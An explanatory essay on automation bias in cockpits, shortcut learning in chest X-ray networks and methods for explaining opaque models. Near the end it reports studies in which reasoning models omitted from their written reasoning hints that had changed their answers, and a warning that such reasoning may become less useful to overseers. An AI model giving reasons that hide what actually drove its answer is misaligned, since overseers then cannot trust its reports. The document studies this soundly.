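# Opaque neural networks in high-stakes decisions: trusting or checking a machine's recommendation under time pressure

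## Automation bias and the cost of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, and it now matters wherever someone has seconds or minutes to accept or question a computer's recommendation. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of experiments, describes a pilot flying a twin-engine airliner who hears a loud bang. The aircraft starts to handle badly and the cockpit smells of smoke. A message on the computer screen says that engine 1 is on fire and should be turned off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. If the pilot turns off the wrong engine, the plane may not reach the nearest airport, but stopping to think may mean flying longer with a fire.

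The pilot here is the operator, the person who receives a machine's recommendation and decides whether to act on it. Checking means taking time to test a recommendation against other evidence before acting. In this cockpit a check is fairly quick, because the pilot can glance at the gauges and knows what each one measures.

A deep neural network's output is harder to check than a colleague's opinion. The network turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs match the known answers well enough. The finished network may hold millions or billions of weights. An engineer can print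 every one and repeat the calculation exactly, but nothing in the printout is labelled as a feature a doctor would recognise, such as a shadow at the base of the left lung. The doctor receives only a label and perhaps a score, such as "pneumonia, 0.87". A colleague who suspected pneumonia could point to the patch that worried her, and the doctor could look at it and disagree, but the label and score don't show what in the image led to them.

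People can see the inputs and outputs of an opaque model, or black box, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other in terms they can judge. A language model will write out reasons when a user asks for them, but those reasons are another output of the same network and may not describe the calculation behind the recommendation.

An engineer could trace a fire message from a 1990s cockpit computer, which was not a neural network, back to a sensor and a threshold. This is largely why the old experiments are still useful. They show what people do with machine advice when the evidence against it is plainly visible, and so how much of the problem exists even without opacity.

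### The errors and their names

An operator makes a commission error by acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as when a pilot follows one and turns off a healthy engine. An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an aircraft on autopilot drifts off its altitude, no alert sounds, and nobody compares the altimeter with the flight plan. Both errors are closely related to complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Researchers measure complacency by comparing how many malfunctions people catch with the automation running and how many they catch when they do the job by hand.

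Overreliance is following the machine when it is wrong, whatever the reason, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. People sometimes have to use a system they distrust. They can also score well by following an accurate system every time, without ever distinguishing its good advice from its bad. Experimenters therefore have to examine responses to right and wrong advice separately to see whether an operator can tell the difference. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature from 2018 onwards for studies of AI advice that measured this objectively, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so most of what researchers know about AI advice at this level of detail comes from people who do not do the job in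 question.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives examples of harm from overreliance, from false legal accusations to deaths. Research on automation bias has paid less attention to under-reliance. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, a philosophical paper that draws on the experiments, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) remark that studies which blame automation bias on too much trust hardly mention the opposite failing. Separate research on "algorithm aversion" does cover it, and finds that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake will often discount or avoid its advice afterwards, even when it outperforms human judgement.

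Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that following a wrong recommendation counts as automation bias only when the operator had contrary evidence available. If two pilots follow the same wrong navigation instruction and only one has instruments that contradict it, only that pilot shows automation bias, because the other had no sign that the instruction was wrong. The researchers would exclude some cases in which contrary evidence existed but the operator had an unreasonable workload or no time to verify anything. On this view, a reader of an accident report cannot attribute the accident to automation bias without knowing what else the operator could have checked and how long checking would have taken.

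### The cockpit experiments

The research began in 1992, when Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist working with NASA, and two colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots followed the advice, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The fifty-point gap is the famous result, but the 25% error rate without automation suggests that some of what passes for automation bias is ordinary error under pressure.

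Mosier and Skitka then built a research programme on the problem at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois. In their main study of professionals, *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on screens, fly scenarios in which both kinds of error were possible. The best-known scenario involved a false engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400 and a crew alerting system that the researchers had programmed to announce the fire. While the pilots prepared for the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

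Almost all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet when the researchers asked them afterwards what they would do about such a message, they said they would reduce the power to idle and leave the engine running, a sensible policy that they had not followed.

Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots described how they had decided, they tended to "remember" cues that would be expected in a real fire but had not been there. The pilots may have misread the instruments at the time, or filled in the gap later while explaining their decision. Either way, an operator's sincere claim to have checked is weak evidence that they did. A log of what was on the screens and where the operator looked would be better evidence.

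Skitka tested with 80 undergraduates whether people would miss the same events without a machine, which the pilot study could not show. Each student sat in front of a screen divided into quarters. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took constant attention. Another showed a map with points at which the student had to press a button. A third showed four gauges that occasionally entered a red zone and returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. For half the students, the last quarter showed messages from an automated aid, which announced events and gave the button to press. The students faced 100 events over eight flights of just over eight minutes each. The aid gave no message for six of these events, and for another six its instruction contradicted the gauges or the map. Skitka told the students in advance that the aid could be wrong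 but that the gauges and map were always right.

On the six silent events, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18, and students with it missed 2.44. (Skitka's discussion elsewhere puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, which does not match 2.44 misses in six; the counts look more reliable.) On the six events with a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and one student never did.

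The aid still improved overall performance. Students who used it handled an average of 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those who worked alone. But the aid by itself was right on 88 events, so students who used it did only about as well as the aid would have done unsupervised, even though they had perfectly accurate instruments on the same screen.

The students were in no danger of a real crash and took part for course credit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a working cockpit. The direction probably does, given how the professional pilots responded to the fire message. Opacity explains none of the effect. To check an instruction, a student only had to look away from the joystick task for a moment, at a gauge a few inches away that she knew to be accurate.

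### A second person, a warning and a sense of duty

Skitka tested whether adding a second person helps when one person fails to look, using 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs of a pilot and a co-pilot. The co-pilot had to watch for events while working through two-digit multiplications, which stood in for the navigation and radio work of a real co-pilot. She also varied what students were told about verifying the aid's instructions. Some heard that they *could*, some that they *must*, and some received an explanation of omission and commission errors and of how people fall into them. For half of the students, every instruction from the aid carried the word "Verify".

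Neither the second person nor the word on the screen made a difference to either kind of error. The order to verify did not help significantly either, with 3.31 commission errors out of six against 3.84 under ordinary instructions. Only explaining the bias had a clear effect, reducing commission errors to 2.59. Omission errors averaged 1.85 and did not change under any condition. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article on crews. In a companion simulation at NASA Ames, professional pilots working in pairs also made these errors, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

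It makes sense that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a student who has heard about commission errors can be suspicious of it. An omission error starts without any such signal, so to catch it a person has to keep scanning gauges that are fine nearly all the time. Even after the successful training, students followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

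In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the data, pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported that link in both students and commercial pilots. Students also made fewer errors when experimenters held them accountable for overall performance or accuracy. Perhaps this did not work on airline pilots because they already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. The finding about felt accountability is also only a correlation. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as responsible, in which case telling careless pilots that they are responsible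 would do little.

### Why people stop looking

Skitka and Mosier's explanation is that people save effort by relying on a message that is usually right instead of gathering evidence. The student data fit this only loosely. Students with the aid did not find the task easier, or report trying less hard, than students without it. They were also no better with the joystick, so if they saved effort on the gauges, they did not visibly spend it elsewhere.

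Another explanation for automation bias is divided attention. A person busy with a joystick or a radio has little attention left for instruments, and looks at the ones the aid points to. This explanation fits the cockpit, but it cannot be the only one, because automation bias also occurs when people have just one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in tasks such as reading an electrocardiogram with a computer's interpretation beside it.

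People may also treat the computer as an authority whose judgment is better than their own. The students in Skitka's first experiment underestimated their aid, which was right 94% of the time when it gave an instruction; they put the figure at about 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who thought that the aid made them more accurate made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match), and those who guessed that it gave bad instructions more often made fewer. Skitka describes the second correlation the other way round, as if the students who thought the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, but her measure was their estimate of how often the aid failed.

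The strongest correlation was with shared responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more silent events (0.44). The analysis covered only 39 students, who filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so some may have been describing behavior they had just noticed in themselves. If people slacken beside a machine because they treat it as a teammate, we would expect them to slacken beside a human teammate too. In the crew experiment, pairs did about as well as individuals, though with two people watching they should have done better.

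Skitka's burning-engine scenario tested whether people fail to see contrary evidence or see it and dismiss it. Seventy students read a story in which the computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and the gauges indicated one in engine 2, then chose between the two 18 times. Each time, she told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, at levels from 50% to 90%. With +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, the average score was 0.01. Most students followed the more reliable source, and they split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the earlier experiments had never looked at the gauges, rather than looking and discounting them.

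That reading is reasonable but has limits. The students were under no time pressure, had both pieces of evidence in front of them, and knew the odds, which operators seldom do. The average of zero also combined students who leaned towards the computer with others who leaned towards the gauges. Two follow-up scenarios found a different bias. People leaned towards action when one source indicated that it was needed and the other indicated that things should be left alone. Sixty-one students who imagined themselves in charge of a nuclear reactor favoured the computer when it indicated a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when they did (−0.38). The bias was stronger when a failure to act might release radioactivity. In the false-fire trial, the message indicated a need for action and the other instruments gave no reason to act, so some of the apparent deference to a computer may have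 been a preference for acting.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias "weak" when the operator does not consult the contrary evidence, and "strong" when the operator knows of that evidence but follows the machine anyway. A better display may correct only the weak form.

The standard synthesis of this research is a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of one process, in which attention shifts away from the raw evidence. The shift depends on the person, the workload and how reliable the machine has been. It also reinforces itself, because each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one feels safer. They called this learned carelessness. On their account, a commission error can happen because the operator never looks at the other instruments, looks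 without taking in what they show, or takes it in and discounts it. They thought the bias was more likely when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. They found it in experts and novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and did not think training or instructions could prevent it, though Skitka's training result is a partial exception.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mostly about process plants such as chemical works. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes watching the machine. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for much more than half an hour, and operators lose the skills needed to take over because they no longer use them. If a plant uses a computer because it weighs more factors, faster,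 than a person could, the operator cannot check its decisions by working them out again and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible even though she was writing about programs that, unlike opaque neural networks, a person could read.

### When a check is worth its delay

More checking is sometimes worse, because a check takes time, can miss the error, and can lead the operator to reject good advice. We can use expected loss to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of catching errors. The rule and numbers below are illustrative.

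Let p be the chance that the machine's advice is wrong, and L1 the loss from acting on wrong advice. Let d be the chance that a check catches a wrong recommendation, and f the chance that a check leads the operator to reject a right one, at a loss of L2. Let C be the cost of the delay. An operator who follows the advice without checking has an expected loss of p × L1. An operator who checks still suffers the errors that slip through, p × (1 − d) × L1, plus the good advice thrown away, (1 − p) × f × L2, plus C. Checking comes out ahead when

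p × d × L1 > (1 − p) × f × L2 + C.

On the left are the errors that the check prevents. On the right is what it costs.

Suppose advice is wrong one time in ten (p = 0.10), a check catches half of the errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly rejects one good recommendation in twenty (f = 0.05), and both losses are set to 1. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 but adds one of 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, not counting delay. The net gain is 0.005, so the check is worthwhile only if the delay does less than one two-hundredth of the harm of a wrong decision. If the check catches 80% of errors, the net gain rises to 0.035, seven times as much. In the table, one number changes at a time from the starting case, and L2 stays at 1.

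| Illustrative case | Errors prevented | Good advice lost | Margin left for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (p = 0.10, d = 0.5, f = 0.05, L1 = 1) | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Check catches more errors (d = 0.8) | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Check catches fewer errors (d = 0.3) | 0.030 | 0.045 | −0.015 |
| Check rejects more good advice (f = 0.10) | 0.050 | 0.090 | −0.040 |
| Machine errs half as often (p = 0.05) | 0.025 | 0.0475 | −0.0225 |
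| Wrong advice does five times the harm (L1 = 5) | 0.250 | 0.045 | 0.205 |

Where the margin is negative, the check does harm even if it takes no time. With equal losses and no delay, the check helps only if the odds that the advice is wrong, p/(1 − p), exceed the ratio f/d. For the check in the starting case, the break-even error rate is about 9%. Below that rate, even a conscientious operator makes things worse by using this mediocre check. As machines improve, either the checks have to improve too or operators have to save them for cases where wrong advice would be especially harmful.

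The rule assumes that an operator who catches an error repairs it fully, but the fallback may also be wrong. It gives C a single value, although a ten-second delay may be harmless in one case and fatal in the next. It treats checking as all or nothing. It leaves out what operators learn from checking about when to trust the machine, which is a reason to check somewhat more than the rule suggests. Operators also rarely know p, let alone d and f.

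This standard can still roughly sort cases. About 6% of the instructions that Skitka's students received were wrong. The students knew the gauges were perfect, so d was close to 1 and f close to 0, and a check was worth making unless it did more than about 6% as much harm as an error. A glance across a screen surely did less harm than that, so by this standard the students should have looked. The pilots with the false fire message are a harder case, because ignoring a real engine fire is far worse than shutting down a healthy engine in a simulator. A large L2 counts against any check that might wrongly dismiss a fire. But the pilots could consult five other indicators, which should have kept f very low, and idling the engine, their own preferred response, would have given them time to look.

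Opacity affects both d and f. A pilot can compare a fire message with a temperature gauge, but a doctor given a score of 0.87 and no reasons has to read the image again herself. If she would have missed the finding on her own, she will probably miss it again and reject correct advice, which raises f. If the network is wrong about an image that would also mislead her, she will agree with it, which lowers d. This is the impossible task that Bainbridge described. Opacity alone does not cause these problems. When independent evidence is quick to get, such as a blood test with a result in a minute, the operator can check an opaque model as easily as a readable one, because the check does not depend on following the calculation.

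A deadline raises C, because each second spent checking becomes more dangerous as the patient deteriorates or the aircraft closes on another. Eventually even an excellent check is not worth making. A hurried check also catches less. Time pressure and opacity make each other worse, because advice without reasons takes longer to test, yet they call for different remedies. A model with readable reasons would help an operator little if they had ten seconds and no second source of evidence, because they would have no time to read the reasons. It might help a lot if they had ten minutes and nothing to test the score against. An operator who had ten minutes and a working gauge but did not look at it would be repeating the error of Skitka's students, from whom nothing was hidden.

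## Chest X-ray networks and what their opacity hid

A doctor who gets a pneumonia score from a neural network cannot tell what in the X-ray produced it. Researchers found that the scores from several chest X-ray networks depended partly on the hospital, the scanner or a metal marker in the corner of the image.

### From pixels to a score

DenseNet-121 is a standard image network used in most of the X-ray studies below. Its input is an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 brightness values. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image, multiplying each weight by the brightness beneath it and adding the products. A grid with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right detects edges, because the products cancel out over an even patch of grey but add up to a large number where dark lung meets bright rib. Later layers do the same with the outputs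 of earlier ones, combining edges into textures and corners, and those into patterns that cover more of the chest. The network learns these patterns in training, without anyone choosing them.

By the last of these layers, the picture has become a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024 feature values at each position. In the simplest version, the network averages each feature over the grid, multiplies it by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.87 corresponds to a total of about 1.9. That total might come from a large cloudy patch in the lung, or from a faint patch plus something about the picture's border that happened to accompany pneumonia in the training images, and the doctor would see 0.87 in both cases.

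An engineer can list the features that contributed most to a score, but the entries would be like "feature 611", which has no name in medicine and may respond to several unrelated things. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a version of DenseNet-121 with 6,963,081 parameters, nearly all of them weights. The score may also not work as a probability. When they compared predicted with actual rates of pneumonia at hospitals new to a network, the slope ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, where 1 would be ideal.

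### Secrecy, training and form

People can find a model opaque for reasons that have nothing to do with neural networks. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) cites the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by the user's lack of technical training, and by the model's complexity.

COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque because its workings are secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know this. She also reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest about as accurately. A judge could check those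 rules against the file in under a minute, so the obstacle to checking is the company's business model. Opacity that comes from a lack of training has a different remedy. A doctor who has never studied statistics may not understand even a short risk formula, but a colleague can teach her to read it.

Disclosing the X-ray networks' weights and teaching people to read code would not have been enough to explain how the networks behaved. Zech and colleagues had every weight and could read code, but they discovered some of what their network was responding to only by going through the images by hand.

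### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept the Indiana images for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

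The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, would have scored 0.861. The network could do this too, since a similar network identified which hospital an image came from with over 99.9% accuracy for both. The drop to 0.815 therefore mostly shows that 0.931 was never a measure of skill at finding pneumonia, rather than that the network lost skill in Indiana.

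To test this, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and all five had the same overall rate of pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate in training set, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
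| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on images from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on images from elsewhere. This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, and Mount Sinai's labels counted some cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. These problems do not easily account for the pattern across the five sets.

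Technicians place the metal markers in the picture to show left and right, and hospitals use different ones. Removing them would not have fixed the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of files had its colours inverted. The researchers realised this only after looking through the images.

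A doctor in Indiana would first have noticed that nearly all the alerts were false. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold at each site so that the network caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was then 27.9% at the two training hospitals and 1.3% in Indiana. Most of the drop occurred because pneumonia was rare in Indiana. Even with the training hospitals' false-alarm rate, only about 3% of Indiana's alerts would have been correct. A readable model would also have produced mostly false alarms for a disease this rare.

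### COVID-19 and the left-right marker

In 2020, researchers rushed to publish networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high reported accuracy. Many had trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned.

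DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset in the usual way, with 408 positive X-rays gathered largely from the figures of scientific papers and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second took both kinds from one region of Spain, which should have been fairer. Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on new images from the same dataset and much worse on images from the other, with AUCs falling from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other. Simpler networks showed a similar drop. Performance also fell when the only positive test images were ones in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes it unlikely that the second dataset was just harder.

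They then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. For the negative patient, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. The positive patient's odds dropped, though the network still called the image positive. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, the odds rarely changed as much. This test used only one pair of images, but it is direct evidence that the markers affected the network's estimate, because only the patch had changed.

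The networks had learned some signs of the disease itself. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does, but it also altered markers and borders. Physics World's account of the audit, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, reports Janizek's finding that changing the network's design had little effect, while collecting better data had a sizable one. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) argues that more data of the same sort may not help, and offers software that screens image collections for such problems before anyone trains a network on them.

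Researchers can screen an image collection for shortcuts without examining the inside of a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", networks that test whether one irrelevant property, such as sharpness, separates images of sick patients from those of healthy people. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

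### The asthma rule

The best argument for readable models comes from an older project on pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each fact about the patient. But the team decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

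Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The team had also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

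The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma effect from the same records. They knew several ways to remove it, but they worried about other rules the networks might have learned that they had not thought of. For example, pregnant women might also get unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. So the team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma effect, but as a single negative weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

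Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It draws a separate curve for each fact, such as age or blood pressure, and adds up their heights, along with a few terms for pairs of facts. Using 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, their 56-term model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason.

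Ordinary accuracy testing would not have caught any of this. The patients held back for testing had received the same care as the rest, so the asthma rule would have improved the model's test score. But a readable model helps only if a reader recognises the error. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicts what doctors know, and a wrong rule that sounded plausible could have gone unnoticed.

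### How a heat map is made

An X-ray consists of pixels, with no variable labelled "asthma" to inspect. The usual substitute is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the network has scored the image.

The simplest kind of saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score S would change if a pixel were made slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel x, as the derivative ∂S/∂x. If a model had two pixels, a and b, and the score were 2a − b, the map would be 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. The map would be the same for every image, even one in which pixel a was black and contributed nothing, because the gradient measures the score's sensitivity to a pixel rather than the pixel's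 contribution to the score.

Integrated gradients, a common refinement, starts from a baseline such as a blank image and changes it gradually into the real one. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂S/∂xᵢ on the path from b to x,

where b is the baseline. DeGrave and colleagues used a version that averages over many baselines, taken from X-rays without COVID-19. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, works with the features in the last image layer instead of the pixels. In DenseNet-121 that layer is the 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide, and the smooth blob that a doctor sees over the lung is an enlargement of something quite coarse.

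### Tests of heat maps

A convincing heat map may have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing networks' trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrawing the map at each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change beyond recognition.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even after everything the network had learned was erased. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its values were scrambled almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized. In a second test, the researchers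 trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was no real pattern to learn, and some maps still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. Several resembled the output of a plain edge detector, which involves no training. Passing these tests isn't enough, because a map can depend on the network and still explain it poorly.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested whether heat maps point to the right place. Two radiologists drew reference outlines around ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a second group of radiologists outlined them independently to show how well people agree. Of the seven heat-map methods tested, Grad-CAM generally did best. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often in relative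 terms. It had the most trouble with lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% worse. It also generally struggled with findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which are the ones a hurried doctor might want help locating. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the second group's on two of the ten findings.

A network can get the answer right while its heat map highlights the wrong place. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the AUC was 0.969, yet the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have recognised the device from something around it, or it may have been working properly and the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which, and a doctor looking at the map would have the same problem.

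Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's output. Rudin shows an image of a husky whose maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same. If a map highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to a cloudy patch there, to the edge of the heart or to grain produced by the scanner.

### Readable models or tested ones

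Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose calculation a person can follow, and stop trying to explain opaque ones. She argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, we could throw the model away and keep the explanation. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten and nobody knows which. She also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions by more than that.

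Her case is strong when the data are a table of meaningful facts, as in the pneumonia records. It is weaker for X-rays, and she grants that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition. She replies that designers can build some readability into image networks without losing accuracy, and that she had yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience and trials showed that it worked. Medicine has also had many elegant explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, add that current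 methods cannot reliably explain a decision about one patient. They prefer thorough testing, including at hospitals that contributed no training data.

The asthma rule is the obvious objection to London, since it would have improved the model's score on an ordinary test. He could answer that this was the wrong test, and that a trial in which the model decided who went home would have exposed the rule, just as drug trials expose bad drugs. It would have, but by sending asthmatics home, and reading one line of a model is a much safer way to find out. Testing at another hospital can also miss shortcuts, because DeGrave and colleagues found that some of them work there too. A network can recognise a patient's sex or position in the picture at a new hospital as well as at the old one, so part of its success there may have nothing to do with the lungs.

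DeGrave and colleagues therefore want explanation methods to be a condition of clinical use, as a way of finding faults. They used their own maps to identify possible faults, which they then tested. After a map highlighted the marker, they moved the marker and watched the score. This test was needed because their maps came from the same family as integrated gradients, a method Adebayo and colleagues had found could look convincing on a partly randomised network. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept this use of explanations by developers and auditors, but reject relying on them at the bedside.

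On this evidence, I think the papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They seem to support using a readable model where one performs as well, and otherwise testing the network at new hospitals and deliberately trying to break it.

### Reading features and written reasons

Since 2025, researchers have made some progress on interpreting the internal activity of neural networks, mostly in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic broke a model's activity into features that people can often label, and traced how those features influence one another. In one example, they told the model about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The researchers found features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication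 of pregnancy that the prompt had not named, in the steps leading to the answer. When they suppressed those features, the suggestion changed.

That is much closer to a colleague's reasons than a heat map is, because it identifies an intermediate diagnosis that a doctor could dispute. But the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic said that analysing even a short prompt took a person a few hours.

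Reading what a language model writes about its own reasoning takes far less time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a tidy argument that left out the hint. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that changes in how companies train their models could make later models' written reasoning less useful to anyone overseeing them.

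### What fits into a few minutes

A doctor with a patient waiting can't use most of these methods. Randomising weights, swapping markers over many images, comparing hospitals and tracing features all take hours or longer, and some require access to the network itself. An auditor can do that work once for all later patients, before anyone depends on the system. The doctor should then receive something short and specific, such as a warning that the network has not been reliable on portable X-rays.

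The main exception is a readable model such as Caruana and colleagues', which can show how much each term added to an individual patient's score. A doctor could look at the largest few terms, see that asthma had lowered the predicted risk, and overrule the score within a minute. She can also compare the terms with facts she knows that aren't in the model, such as that the patient lives alone.

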